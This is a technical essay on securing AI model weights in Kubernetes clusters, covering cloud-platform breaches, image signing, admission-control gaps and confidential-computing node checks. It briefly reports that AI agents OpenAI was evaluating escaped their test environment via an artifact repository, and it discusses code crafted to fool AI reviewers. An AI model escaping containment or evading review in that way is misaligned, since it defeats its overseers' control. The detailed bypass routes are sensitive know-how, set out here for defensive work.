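In 2024, Wiz researchers uploaded a model with code in its pickle file to Hugging Face. At the time, Hugging Face ran such models even if its scanner had flagged them, and the code ran in a pod on a shared Kubernetes cluster. From there the researchers obtained the node's identity and read secrets that could have given them access to other customers' models. They then tested Spaces, a separate service that builds and hosts customers' applications. Code that ran during a build could reach an internal container registry shared by other customers and overwrite any image in it.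 Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal registries.

Hugging Face resolved the issues and strengthened the separation around the machines that run models. It continued to allow pickle because so many people still used it, and relied on scanning, warnings and isolation. That policy is reasonable for a public site whose purpose is to run other people's models, but it would make little sense on a developer's own nodes that hold model weights.

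Wiz also reported a flaw to Replicate, another hosting company, in January 2024. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* says the flaw could have exposed the prompts and results of all Replicate's customers.

SAP AI Core, the business software company's service for training and running models, had the most extensive problems. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how researchers with an ordinary customer account got past the limits on their pod's network traffic. Several internal services then accepted their requests without a login. One was an old deployment tool, which disclosed credentials to read and change the contents of SAP's container registry and its artifact repository, a server that stores software packages and other build outputs. The tool also let the researchers deploy a pod with full administrative rights over the cluster. A customer could therefore have replaced the programs that SAP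 ran for other customers, or read their models.

SAP received the report on 25 January 2024 and released a first fix three weeks later. Wiz then found two new flaws that bypassed it, and SAP had fixed all the reported flaws by 15 May. No customer data was compromised. TechTarget reports that all three companies addressed the weaknesses. It quotes Wiz's Luttwak as saying that containers aren't a secure enough barrier between customers.

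Both companies confirmed and fixed the problems, so these cases are good evidence that a path from one customer's pod to a shared registry existed at each of them. They don't show how common such paths are. The cases are also more than two years old, and Wiz has an interest in publicising them because it sells cloud security products. These platforms exist to run customers' code, so the researchers could run their own, which an attacker on a model developer's cluster may not be able to do.

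A cluster closed to outside customers can still run untrustworthy code. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment through an artifact repository, as OpenAI later disclosed and Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

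## Signing, admission checks and human approval of changes

A developer can't guarantee that attackers stay out of every registry, cache and file store on the release path, so the usual defence is to check a program's signature just before it runs. The signature of an image is a short value that the signer computes from the image's digest with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that content. An attacker who controls a registry can still supply the wrong image, but can't produce a valid signature for it.

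A signature means little if the signer doesn't know what went into the image. Developers therefore link the signature to earlier checks, starting with checks of the source code.

### One image through the chain

The table shows how the engineer's bug fix to the model server goes through a full chain of checks, although a team may use only some of them.

| Link | What happens to the release | Attack it stops | What still gets through |
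|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed source | A second engineer approves the fix | One person or one stolen account adds malicious code | A change that fools the reviewer |
| Isolated build | A clean machine compiles the approved source | Another job alters the build | A malicious library; a compromised build service |
| Signed provenance | The build service signs a record of the source, the build process and the image's digest | Someone uploads an image made elsewhere | Malicious code in the source or its libraries |
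| Signed image | The release system signs the digest | A registry or cache supplies a different image | An old signed image with a known flaw |
| Signed model files | The model's owner signs a list of the files' digests | A model registry or file store supplies a different model | Theft of the real files |
| Check before the start | The cluster compares the image and its records with a policy | An authorised user deploys an image that skipped a step | Anything from someone who controls the check |

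Provenance describes how an image was made, while an image signature can also mean that someone approved the image for use, for example after tests.

SLSA matches past attacks to the checks that could have stopped them. A contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, added a change that redirected cryptocurrency to the contractor. A second reviewer could have caught it. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders compromised the build platform and inserted malicious code during each build, so reviewing the source code couldn't have revealed it. At Codecov, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage from which customers downloaded the company's software. Checking provenance would have exposed the file, because the expected build process hadn't produced it.

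### SLSA, Sigstore and model signing

SLSA grades builds by how hard their provenance is to forge. At Level 1 the provenance record only has to exist, which helps to catch mistakes, according to SLSA's *Security levels*. At Level 2 a hosted build service signs the record, and at Level 3 that service is also hardened. SLSA rates the protection against tampering as weak at Level 2 and strong at Level 3, mainly because a build runs arbitrary code. At Level 3 the service has to keep its signing key out of that code's reach and stop one build from influencing another.

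Provenance helps only if someone checks it. SLSA expects whoever receives a package to know what its provenance should contain and what it does contain, and to compare the two. The malicious TanStack packages would still have passed a simple comparison, because their signed records were accurate.

Instead of using such records, a developer could try setting permissions so that only the build service can upload images. SLSA advises against relying on this because such configurations are "almost impossible to get right and keep right". Many Kubernetes permissions amount to control of a node, which supports that advice.

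SLSA doesn't assess code quality or whether the producer is honest. A package's level also doesn't cover its dependencies, so a model server can reach Level 3 while containing a library with no provenance. Version 1.2 of the specification added separate levels for source code, which cover how changes enter a repository.

A thief who copies a signing key can sign anything until the owner notices. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys. A person or a build job logs in to a certificate service, which issues a certificate that expires within minutes. The signer signs the image's digest with a temporary key, records the signature in a public log and discards the key. Before running the image, a cluster checks that the signature came from the expected identity, such as the release job in the model server's repository.

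With Sigstore, there is no long-lived signing key to steal. But an attacker who runs code inside the release job can obtain a certificate in that job's name and sign with it, as in the TanStack case. Someone can detect the false signature by comparing Sigstore's log with the list of real releases. A developer that doesn't want to publish the names of its internal images can run a private copy of Sigstore.

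Model Signing, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, applies the same idea to models. Its tool computes a digest for every file in a model's directory, lists the digests in one record and signs the record. Covering the whole directory matters because configuration files can redirect the program that loads the model. That program recomputes the digests and should stop if any file differs.

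Model signing protects against tampering but doesn't keep the weights secret, since a thief can copy signed weights as easily as unsigned ones. An older model with a valid signature also passes the check, so the policy has to specify the version. The check runs in a program on the weight node, and an attacker who replaces that program can leave the check out, so the program's image has to be checked first.

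### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google has run a chain like this for years on Borg, its internal orchestration system. Google (2019) described the final check, called Binary Authorization for Borg, as a way to reduce insider risk. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), who work on security at Google Cloud, still present Binary Authorization as the way Google verifies where its code came from.

The check closes a gap that permissions leave open. As Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* points out, an insider with the right to deploy can bypass the pipeline, and someone in a hurry may skip the tests. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes how a change reaches production:

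1. At least one engineer other than the author approves the change, and the system's owners have to agree to it.
2. A build system, isolated from the employees who use it, compiles the code and signs its provenance.
3. An employee or a program asks Borg to run the result under a particular service's identity.
4. Borg Prime, the central controller, checks the job against that service's policy, even if whoever made the request has permission to deploy.
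5. If the job passes, Borg Prime gives it a certificate, with which it can identify itself to other services.

The certificate makes access to data depend on the result of the check. An unapproved program that gets onto a machine by some other route has no certificate of its own, so a data store that requires one will refuse it. For a model developer, this would protect weights in storage, but not weights already in the memory of a machine that an attacker controls.

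By default, the policy also covers configuration, so changes to a job's command-line settings need the same review as code. Changes to the policy are code changes and need review too. Reviewing the settings matters because many images contain general-purpose tools, and a pod that runs a properly signed image with a different command can do something its reviewers never considered. A check on the image alone would let that pod start.

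Google credits part of its success to uniformity, since most of its teams already used one repository, one build system and one review process. A developer with a dozen separate pipelines would have more work. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization documentation* describes a version for Kubernetes on Google's cloud, but customers have to supply the reviews and builds themselves.

The design has known gaps. Google often can't apply the same review to every change that outside developers make to open-source code. It also considers human review before deployment a poor fit for the iterative development of machine-learning code, where it uses other controls that it doesn't describe. Google's account is detailed but doesn't include figures on how many bad deployments the check has blocked or how many services have an exception.

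### Why a check in the API server can't restrain the API server

Kubernetes applies admission control after it has identified who sent a request and checked that the account's roles allow it. To check signatures, operators usually install an admission webhook, which looks up the signature of each new pod's image, checks it against a policy and tells the API server whether to accept the pod. A well-designed webhook also replaces the image's tag with the digest it has just checked, so that moving the tag after the check can't change which image is downloaded.

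Several ordinary settings can weaken this check:

- If the webhook doesn't respond, the API server can reject the request or let it through. Letting it through means that an attacker who can crash the webhook can also bypass it.
- Rejecting the request can turn a failed webhook into an outage, because the cluster can't start new pods, perhaps including the webhook's own. Operators therefore often exempt namespaces such as kube-system, and anyone who can create pods there avoids the check.
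- Kubernetes lets authorised users add a temporary debugging container to a running pod. A webhook that examines only new pods will miss it.
- Admission control doesn't apply to requests that only read records, so it can't stop an account from reading Secrets.

Even if an operator fixes all of these, the check restrains only the API server's users. The API server calls the webhook and acts on the reply, so an attacker who controls the server can skip the call. Someone who can write directly to etcd also avoids the check. The kubelet doesn't normally verify signatures and will start whatever the API server's records specify.

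Borg's design has the same dependency. Borg Prime both requests the check and issues the certificates, so an attacker who controlled it could presumably issue a certificate to any job. Google says that strict automated requirements and manual controls protect the systems that enforce the policy, but it gives no details. Removing the dependency requires the node to run a check that the control plane can't switch off.

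Static pods bypass admission control even if the API server is uncompromised. The kubelet can start pods from files in a directory on its own node, and Kubernetes installations often use this feature to start the control plane. The kubelet then sends the API server a copy of the pod's record. If admission control rejects the copy, the pod keeps running but is missing from the API server's list of pods, so an operator who looks only there won't see it.

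Adding a static pod requires writing to the node's disk, so an attacker who can do it usually controls the node already. Static pods are a greater concern when an attacker can edit the node image or the tool that builds it. The attacker can then include a static pod in every new weight node, and no signature policy in the cluster will check it. Worker nodes rarely need static pods, so operators can disable them there.

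The earlier example of eight components, each with a 1% yearly risk, gives a rough idea of what the chain achieves. Signatures remove the container registry and the model registry as routes to theft. A check that covers configuration removes the deployment controller as well. Genuine two-person approval reduces the risk from source approvals to 0.01%. The signing service and the webhook are new components, but they are small, so suppose that the developer can hold each to 0.1%. The total risk is then

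1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.9999 × 0.999² ≈ 4.1%,

compared with 7.7% before. Nearly all of it comes from the build service, the API server, the privileged add-on and the node runtime. The chain is worth having, but two of those four are parts of the orchestration system that no image signature can constrain, and a third runs on every node with administrator-level rights.

### Emergency overrides and exceptions

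Every such system needs a plan for outages in which the check blocks the repair. On Borg, a developer can set an emergency flag and deploy code that nobody has reviewed. Google requires a written justification, logs the job with a snapshot of its code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. A separate process looks at least once a day for running jobs that don't meet the current policy.

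Logs and notices work well against misuse that the company can reverse afterwards, but it can't reverse the theft of weights. Copying a terabyte of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes, so a thief could finish before anyone has read the notice. RAND is stricter and considers it critical, from its third security level (SL3), that nobody can bypass two-person approval of security-relevant code. SL3 aims to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and RAND gives a "force submit" feature as an example of what to remove.

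The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile because most emergencies call for a return to the last version that worked, which already has a valid signature. A developer can let one person on call restore any recently approved image, and require two people to approve anything new on a weight node. The list of approved images has to stay short, though, or an attacker could use that right to restore an old version with a known flaw.

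Lasting exceptions are harder to control than emergency ones. Google lets some services opt out of blocking with adequate justification, and services without sensitive data can turn the check off entirely. Exempting those services is sensible only if they are classified correctly. For example, a monitoring agent may handle no sensitive data itself but still run with administrator rights on a server that holds the weights.

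### What AI developers have disclosed

Anthropic's May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 protections is one of the more detailed public accounts by a model developer. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the clusters the company used to train its models at the time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports how the company tightened security in its research environments after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

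| Source | Stated | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Extra reviews for some changes, signed commits, a build pipeline based on SLSA, two-party approval for access to weights | The SLSA level; whether weight nodes or their control plane reject unsigned images |
| OpenAI, June 2024 | Kubernetes roles, admission policies, multi-party approval of infrastructure changes and of access to weights | Whether admission policies check signatures; who can change those policies |
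| OpenAI, August 2026 | Stronger sandboxes, fewer shared services, fewer standing privileges | How it approves changes; whether it signs images; anything about Kubernetes |
| Google, May 2024 | Review, signed provenance and a check before every Borg job, with exceptions | Whether Gemini's weights fall under the strict default; what replaces human review for machine-learning code |

A company may have controls that nobody has described publicly, but outsiders can't give it credit for them. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it deliberately withheld details of how it detects intruders, and other developers have the same reason to withhold such details.

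Anthropic requires employees who need access to weights to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and obtain a second person's approval, which expires after a limited time. This rule doesn't cover someone who replaces the model server through the deployment pipeline, because they never request access. Protection there depends on the reviews and the build pipeline. Important files in the repositories have designated owners, but Anthropic doesn't specify which changes receive the extra reviews. The report describes "binary allowlisting", which permits only approved programs to run, as a control on employees' devices rather than on weight nodes.

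The most relevant limit of Anthropic's standard is that the only insiders it covers are those without access to systems that process weights. Insiders who have such access, or can request it, are out of scope, as are the most capable state attackers. A cluster administrator for the weight nodes would seem to be excluded. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it still had "exceptions and bypasses" to reduce. It said at the time that it was continuing to improve its defences against sophisticated insiders.

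OpenAI gave more detail in 2024 about how it secured orchestration on its research clusters. Its admission policies limited containers' privileges and network access, which would stop many attacks that begin with a privileged pod. Merging code into the deployment branch required approval from several people, and OpenAI restricted who could create or start infrastructure pipelines. An automated process enforced the expected configuration, usually several times a day. OpenAI allowed exceptions, with compensating controls, where research needed them. This account doesn't establish how OpenAI protected the servers that handled public requests.

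The August 2026 changes respond to a different threat, code that OpenAI's own models write and run. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some work on its research clusters and restored it case by case. A significant number of workloads for Astra, then an unreleased model, were still on hold. The company now requires stronger isolation for programs that execute model-written code. Its network controls are designed so that an attacker who compromises one workload or supporting service can't reach the internet or other internal networks through that alone. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its main security document, most of which dates from 2023.

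Removing shared services and standing privileges tightens the trust boundary by reducing the number of components that can reach a weight node. Even after these changes, one administrator might still be able to alter what a weight node runs.

### What RAND and the SL5 draft require

RAND's definition of sensitive interactions covers direct access to the weights, code that can access them, and any code or configuration that affects the system's security. It therefore includes orchestration changes, such as a change to the model server's Deployment or to an admission policy.

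At SL3, at least two people must approve updates to sensitive code, and security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect. The developer also keeps a read-only "gold image" of all software that matters to the weights' security and frequently compares the running copies with it. This comparison can catch what an admission check missed, including a static pod's program, as long as it doesn't rely on the compromised machine to report its own contents.

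SL4, meant to stop most operations by leading state-backed groups, adds a delay of at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of a change to the code that gives access to the weights. RAND reasons that an attacker who controls several employees' devices could otherwise propose and approve a change overnight. The delay gives those employees a working day to notice. It also slows urgent security fixes, a drawback RAND accepts at this level.

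SL4 allows only trusted applications on devices with access. RAND warns that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages. RAND asks for SLSA Level 3 for all software but calls this "far from a guarantee", partly because the 2024 specification didn't address tampering with source code. SLSA's new source levels partly address this, but the developer still has to check each dependency separately.

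*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It is a non-binding first draft from a non-profit task force, but its acknowledgements include the heads or deputy heads of security at OpenAI and Anthropic. It adapts rules from a US government catalogue of security controls.

Rule CM-7(5) allows software to run inside a Weight Enclave, an isolated network for systems with direct access to the weights, only if the developer has tested, approved and signed it. The draft bans interactive coding there, such as in notebooks, where a researcher types a command and immediately sees the result. An interactive session has no finished program to review or sign, so allowing one would let any code run. The ban will hinder researchers who study a model's internal workings most, because they need the weights and often don't know their next step until they have seen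 the last result.

Another rule, SI-7(15), requires the AI accelerators to verify that code is signed, including the small programs that perform individual calculations. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that this isn't enough either, since an attacker may combine approved operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. RAND gives the example of a function that returns one weight at a time, which looks harmless but lets someone who calls it often enough obtain the whole model. Reviewers therefore have to consider what a program permits over many runs.

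Rule AC-3(2), on dual authorisation, requires two people to approve privileged commands, especially those that involve the weights or their encryption keys. For operations on weights, one of the two must be a custodian with the highest of the draft's five personnel clearances. The draft suggests enforcing this through an approval workflow or by splitting a cryptographic secret between people. Splitting the secret is stronger, because an administrator who can turn off a workflow can't supply the missing part of the secret. But each organisation chooses which commands the rule covers, so if it leaves out changes to the admission policy or the node image, one person could still open a path to the weights.

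### Two-person approval when AI writes the code

These rules assume that an attacker must compromise or deceive two people who judge a change separately. When a model writes the code, it is less clear who those two people are.

| Who writes the change | Who approves it | People who have to examine it |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer | A second engineer | Two |
| A model, with an engineer who checks its work | A second engineer | Two |
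| A model, at an engineer's request | The same engineer | One |
| A model | A model, with an engineer who confirms | One at most |
| A model | A model | None |

AI tools can have their own accounts, so a repository may record two names in all five cases. A policy that counts approvals regardless of account type will treat all five cases as equal.

The volume of code is a problem even when people approve the changes. Suppose 20 reviewers each spend six hours a day on reviews and the company makes 300 changes a day. They can spend 24 minutes on each change. If AI raises the number of changes to 3,000 a day, they have only 2.4 minutes for each, even though the approval rule hasn't changed.

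AI review can relieve that pressure, and it may find flaws that tired people miss. Suppose, for illustration, that a human reviewer misses 30% of malicious changes and a model misses 20%, independently. Together they miss 6%. If the human relaxes because the model has already approved the change, and misses 80%, the pair still misses only 16%, which is better than the human alone. But an attacker who can fool the model every time gets past the relaxed human 80% of the time, up from 30%. AI review can therefore catch more malicious changes on average while making a skilled attacker more likely to succeed.

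Thiergart and colleagues list code designed to mislead AI reviewers among the threats to screen for, and concede that the best available defences are not enough against sophisticated adversaries. Using the same model to write and review code makes the problem worse, since both steps may have the same blind spot. A two-person rule has a similar weakness if the same single sign-on service can act as both approvers.

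If an AI developer uses its own model to review changes to the servers that hold that model's weights, anyone who can alter the model can influence what runs on those servers. Even an attacker who can only switch the review service to an altered model, for instance through a model registry, could have that model approve a change that steals the weights. To prevent this, the developer can require a person to approve any code that runs on those servers, even when a model has already approved it.

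In 2025, Anthropic used Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and to speed up re-review when people had already approved a change and it then received a small update. Anthropic didn't specify whether Claude's approval could ever replace a person's. These updates need careful review because an attacker can get a harmless change approved and then add one malicious line. In 2024, OpenAI used GPT-4 for the narrower task of suggesting which access role an employee should request, and people made the decision.

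Those limits may be hard to keep. OpenAI now expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and it relies heavily on monitoring what they do. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. That may be quick enough to stop a long series of harmful actions, but a fast connection could carry a terabyte out in 15 minutes.

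The SL5 draft lets models write and run experiments without full human review in confined environments outside the enclaves, but requires code to pass testing and signing before it enters the enclaves. People can then spend their limited time reviewing changes where a mistake could expose the weights. This works only if the enclave's own deployment tools and admission policies count as enclave code, and if a model's review can block a change to them but never serve as one of the two approvals.

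## Nodes that refuse unauthorized workloads

Someone who controls the API server can bypass any signature check that the API server performs. Several recent designs therefore move the check to the node that runs the program, where the control plane can't switch it off. The control plane still picks nodes, restarts failed pods and rolls out new versions, but nodes can reject its instructions. If such a design works, an attacker who takes over the control plane can shut the model server down but can't read or alter the weights.

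These designs rely on the encrypted memory of confidential virtual machines and on attestation, which lets an outsider check what a machine started with. Red Hat's *Introduction to attestation* treats all infrastructure software as untrusted, including the Kubernetes control plane. Encrypted memory alone doesn't protect a workload from that software, because an attacker who can choose the programs inside the encrypted machine doesn't need to read its memory from outside. The designs differ mainly in how much of a pod's record they check before anything runs.

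### Parma's execution policy

*Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues at Microsoft's Azure Research, 2023) describes one of the strictest checks. Microsoft uses the system in Azure Container Instances, which runs customers' containers. Each group of containers gets its own confidential virtual machine, where a program called the guest agent creates the containers on instructions from the host.

When the virtual machine starts, the hardware measures its operating system and the guest agent. The host supplies everything that comes later, including the images, the environment variables (named settings that a program reads when it starts) and the commands. A dishonest host could start the expected containers, wait for an outside service to check the attestation report and release a secret, and then add containers that expose the machine to attack. The report would have been accurate when the service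 checked it. A newer report wouldn't help, because the host can always make its change after the last check.

The remedy is an execution policy, a file in which the customer lists what the guest agent may do. It takes effect in four steps:

1. The customer writes the policy and computes its digest.
2. The host starts the virtual machine with that digest in a field of the attestation report that nobody can change afterwards.
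3. The guest agent receives the policy itself, computes its digest and compares the two.
4. Before each action, the agent consults the policy and refuses anything it doesn't allow.

If a host substitutes a looser policy, the digest in the report also changes, so a key service that checks for the original digest will withhold the keys.

The policy covers 17 kinds of action. The agent checks the digest of each image layer before mounting it, and checks the order of the layers before combining them into a file system. The order matters because a file in an upper layer hides any file of the same name below it, so approved layers in the wrong order can produce a program that nobody approved. Before starting a container, the agent checks the command, the environment variables, the working directory and the mounts (outside storage that the container will see as its own directories). Other rules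 cover debugging information, logs and commands run in containers that have already started.

Johnson and colleagues argue by induction that this protects the containers for as long as they run. The measurement establishes a good starting state, and every action the policy allows leads from one good state to another, so no sequence of allowed actions can lead to a bad one. The protection therefore depends on what the policy allows. If the customer allows a command shell, an attacker can use it without leaving the "good" states. Johnson and colleagues accept this, and expect the people whose data is at stake to check whether the policy is acceptable to them.

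### Where C8s draws the boundary

C8s, an earlier design that the vendor Confidential.ai published in April 2026, also has the node check image digests against a signed list. It can place the hardware boundary around either a node or a pod.

With a node-level boundary, the whole worker node is one confidential virtual machine. The enforcer, a plug-in to the container runtime, checks each container's digest before the container starts. The pods on the node share one kernel, and Asad and colleagues concede that a kernel exploit would let one pod read another's memory, as on any ordinary node. Every add-on inside that virtual machine must therefore still be trusted with the weights.

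By default, the boundary is at the pod level, so each pod is its own confidential virtual machine. The node starts these machines but can't read their memory. This works even on a managed service whose nodes lack the necessary hardware, because the cloud provider can create a separate confidential virtual machine for each pod.

A pod-level boundary leaves a gap, however. The startup measurement covers the software that boots the pod, but not the container image, which the pod downloads afterwards. The host can't observe this download, so the check has to move inside the pod. C8s offers three ways to do that, alone or in combination:

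- **A fixed list of digests** is part of the measured configuration, so attestation proves that the pod can run only those images. This gives the strongest guarantee, but every change to the list requires a new configuration.
- **A customer's public key** takes the place of the list, and the pod accepts any image that the customer has signed. This is the default on platforms with many customers, who can then release new images without the platform's help.
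- **Encrypted images** can be opened only by pods whose attestation satisfies the key's release rules. This hides an image's contents from other machines, but doesn't prove which image a pod is running.

The fixed list seems the best choice for weight nodes. They run few images, and a developer that already reviews each release can reasonably rebuild a configuration as well. A signing key is more convenient, but a node that relies on one will also run old signed images with known flaws unless another rule excludes them.

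Asad and colleagues list five attacks a compromised control plane might attempt, with a defence against each. The last column of the table below adds what each defence depends on.

| Attack by the control plane | Defence in C8s | What the defence depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Start a malicious container beside the model server | The enforcer rejects its digest | An honest list, and approved images that nobody can misuse |
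| Read secrets from environment variables | A key service sends secrets directly to attested pods | The key service and its release rules |
| Add a malicious node to the cluster | The node can't produce a valid attestation report | Sound hardware that nobody has tampered with |
| Read the traffic between pods | Pods encrypt all of it | The service that issues their certificates |
| Pose as one of two pods that communicate | Each pod demands a certificate that only attested pods can get | The same certificate service |

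They conclude that a compromised control plane can cause nothing worse than an outage. They argue this from the design alone, without attack tests to support it. The defences against the last four attacks look sound if the hardware and the certificate service are sound, but the defence against the first depends on an assumption that often fails.

Asad and colleagues aren't consistent about who signs the list of permitted images. They place the company's own operators outside the trust boundary, yet in one passage an operator signs the list and performs the one manual check that all later checks depend on. In another passage, the build system signs the list with a key that no operator can reach. An operator who can sign alone can approve a program that copies the weights, so for a weight node, changes to the list need the same two-person approval as changes to the code.

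### Why a digest check is not enough

A digest identifies the files in an image, but the pod's record determines what the node does with them, and the control plane writes that record.

It can change the command so that a general-purpose tool in the image starts instead of the model server. It can change the settings, for example by setting an environment variable that turns on a debugging mode or makes the server fetch its model from another address. It can also mount an outside directory, either over one in the image, so that the program loads files the digest doesn't cover, or as a place for a program to write a copy of the weights. The digest is still correct in every case, so the enforcer lets the container start.

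Encrypting the model files doesn't solve the problem. In C8s, the key service releases a model's key if the measured boot software, the image's digest and the rules for that key all match. None of these conditions covers the command, so an approved image that starts with a different command would apparently still receive the key. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the enforcer checks digests rather than behaviour, and describe no check on commands, settings or mounts. C8s does restrict pods' traffic to attested destinations, which would make it harder to get a copy of the model out.

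A smaller image reduces the danger. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty base image and adding only the libraries that the program needs. But many model servers are written in Python, and a Python interpreter runs whatever code its command line contains. A developer can't remove the interpreter without rewriting the server, so the node must also check the command.

### Confidential Containers and its policy

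The open-source project Confidential Containers makes such checks possible on ordinary Kubernetes. CNCF TAG Security's *Confidential Containers Self-assessment* describes the project's basic unit as a pod inside a confidential virtual machine, with policies that an outsider can check through attestation. CNCF's *Automating Confidential Containers (CoCo) infrastructure with Kyverno* (2026) calls the control plane "explicitly untrusted", so the runtime environment has to verify any pod specification before using it. The pod receives its attestation server details, image policy and agent policy as startup data, which attestation covers.

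The agent policy does the same job as Parma's execution policy. It restricts the Kata agent, the program that starts containers inside the virtual machine. According to Confidential Containers, a compromised control plane could otherwise try to run commands in a container, launch unauthorised images or extract secrets. Release notes for early versions of Confidential Containers warned that the measurements didn't cover environment variables and that the agent didn't validate requests to mount storage.

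The protection still depends on configuration. Red Hat's *Update kata-agent policy docs for CoCo*, a documentation task for version 1.10 of its product, calls the default agent policy "permissive". It recommends a stricter policy that blocks requests to read a container's output, run a new process in it or replace the policy. If a developer keeps a permissive default, the model server's memory is encrypted, but the control plane may still be able to run commands inside the server.

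A strict policy is hard to write because some settings change for good reasons. For instance, Kubernetes gives each pod environment variables containing the addresses of other services, which nobody knows in advance. Slides from the 2025 FOSDEM conference outline a compromise in which the policy fixes what never changes, such as image digests, allows specific kinds of variation, and rejects all other requests to the agent.

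Tools can generate most of such a policy. Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems, downloads every layer of a pod's images to compute checksums, then derives the permitted arguments and environment variables from the deployment files. If an attacker alters those files before Contrast reads them, the policy will permit the malicious setting, so someone has to review the files when the policy is generated.

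Even a complete policy of this kind has gaps. Edgeless Systems lists three in its current version: the host can start containers in any order or leave some out, it can omit environment variables, and volumes other than the container's root volume have no integrity checks. On a weight node, the host might leave out a helper container that restricts network traffic, or a variable that turns on a security feature. The lack of integrity checks is probably the most serious gap, because programs often read their configuration from such volumes.

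*Trusted Container Extensions for Container-based Confidential Computing* (Brasser, Jauernig and colleagues, 2022) offers an alternative to checking the orchestrator's instructions, in which the container's owner sends commands to the protected machine over an encrypted channel. The host loads the encrypted image, but only the owner can tell the machine to run it. This removes most of the difficulty of writing a policy, but the owner, or a service acting for the owner, must take part every time a container starts. The design also requires a trusted virtual machine on each host, which a third party deploys and manages.

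### A protected program with little to configure

*Confidential Inference Systems*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (now Irregular), assumes that attackers control every machine and network outside the protected environment. It sets out principles for a confidential inference system but doesn't report that Anthropic has built one.

Parma has to constrain an orchestrator that sends many kinds of instruction. In the inference design, the host has much less to decide because it launches one finished program in a "secure enclave" (here an isolated program or virtual machine, unlike the SL5 draft's Weight Enclave, which is a network). The program can communicate only through one predefined channel. It decrypts the weights, loads the model and answers requests, and must do nothing else with the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the same program could serve many models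 and might rarely change, which would make a thorough audit practical and keep the list of approved versions short.

In return, operators lose the usual ways of investigating a fault. The paper warns against any debugging mode that can still decrypt weights, since an attacker could use it too. To diagnose a faulty server, an engineer would have to reproduce the problem elsewhere or build and approve a new version with extra logging.

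The design also leaves three weaknesses outside the protected environment. The first is the build environment, which the paper calls an "extremely fruitful target" because malicious code added there would run next to the decrypted weights. The second is the ability to edit the rules for releasing the model's key. The third arises if the developer retires a version because of a flaw but leaves it in the release rules. An attacker can then start the old version, exploit the flaw and obtain the weights. A compromised control plane could request such a rollback, so removing old versions from the rules is as urgent as deploying the fix.

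### The eight components again

In the earlier example of eight components, each with a 1% yearly risk of compromise, the risk of weight theft depends heavily on what the node checks. The table marks the components whose compromise could allow theft.

| Component | No check on the node | Digest check only | Commands, settings, mounts and model files also fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source approvals | Inside | Inside | Inside |
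| Build service | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Container registry | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Model registry | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Deployment controller | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| API server | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Key that signs the list | Not used | Inside | Inside |
| Privileged node add-on | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Node runtime | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Total yearly risk | 7.7% (eight) | 7.7% (eight) | 4.9% (five) |

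With a digest check alone, the container registry leaves the boundary and the signing key takes its place, so the total doesn't change. The API server and the deployment controller stay inside because they can still start an approved image in a harmful way. Fixing the rest of the pod's record and the model files removes both of them, along with the model registry, and the risk falls to

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

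The calculation still uses the invented 1% and assumes that compromises are independent. It also assumes a node-level boundary, flawless hardware and attestation, approved programs without exploitable bugs, and a signer who reviews the settings as well as the image. It leaves out the service that releases keys and the people who control that service's rules. Counting them as a sixth component at 1% would raise the total to 5.9%.

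The equal totals understate the benefit of the digest check, because a signing key is easier to protect than a busy registry. If the key's risk is 0.1%, the total falls to 6.9% in the middle column and 4.0% in the last. The digest check also makes an attack through the API server harder, because the attacker has to find something useful in an approved image.

The chain of signatures and reviews reached 4.1% earlier, but only by assuming genuine two-person approval of source code and a 0.1% risk for each new component. On the same terms, the strict node check gives

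1 − 0.99³ × 0.9999 × 0.999 ≈ 3.1%.

Most of the remaining risk comes from the build service, the add-on and the node runtime. A pod-level boundary would remove the add-on too, because the add-on would run on the host, outside the pod's encrypted memory. That would leave four components, with a total risk of 3.9% if each carries the original 1%. The pod's own operating system and agent would then take over the role of the node runtime.

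None of this reduces the risk of an outage. All eight original components can still stop the service, and so can the new ones. If C8s' certificate service fails, new pods can't join the encrypted network, and running pods keep working only until their certificates expire, which takes hours.

### What testing found

The calculation assumes the protective software is sound. Liu and colleagues tested that assumption and found twelve new bugs in such systems. They examined Confidential Containers, as well as Gramine, Occlum and Mystikos, which protect individual processes with an older Intel technology called SGX. Their tool, TBouncer, has one part inside the protected environment and another on the host. Each part sends unusual inputs to the other, which records what arrives.

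They group the problems into six attack vectors:

- false answers from the host to a program's system calls
- shared memory that the host can alter
- exhaustion of resources
- malicious data from virtual devices
- replay of old copies of files
- abuse of orchestration interfaces

The findings include three CVEs, the public identifiers for security flaws. Occlum had eight of the twelve bugs, Mystikos two, and Gramine and Confidential Containers one each. The totals are therefore better evidence about SGX systems than about the confidential virtual machines that a GPU cluster would use.

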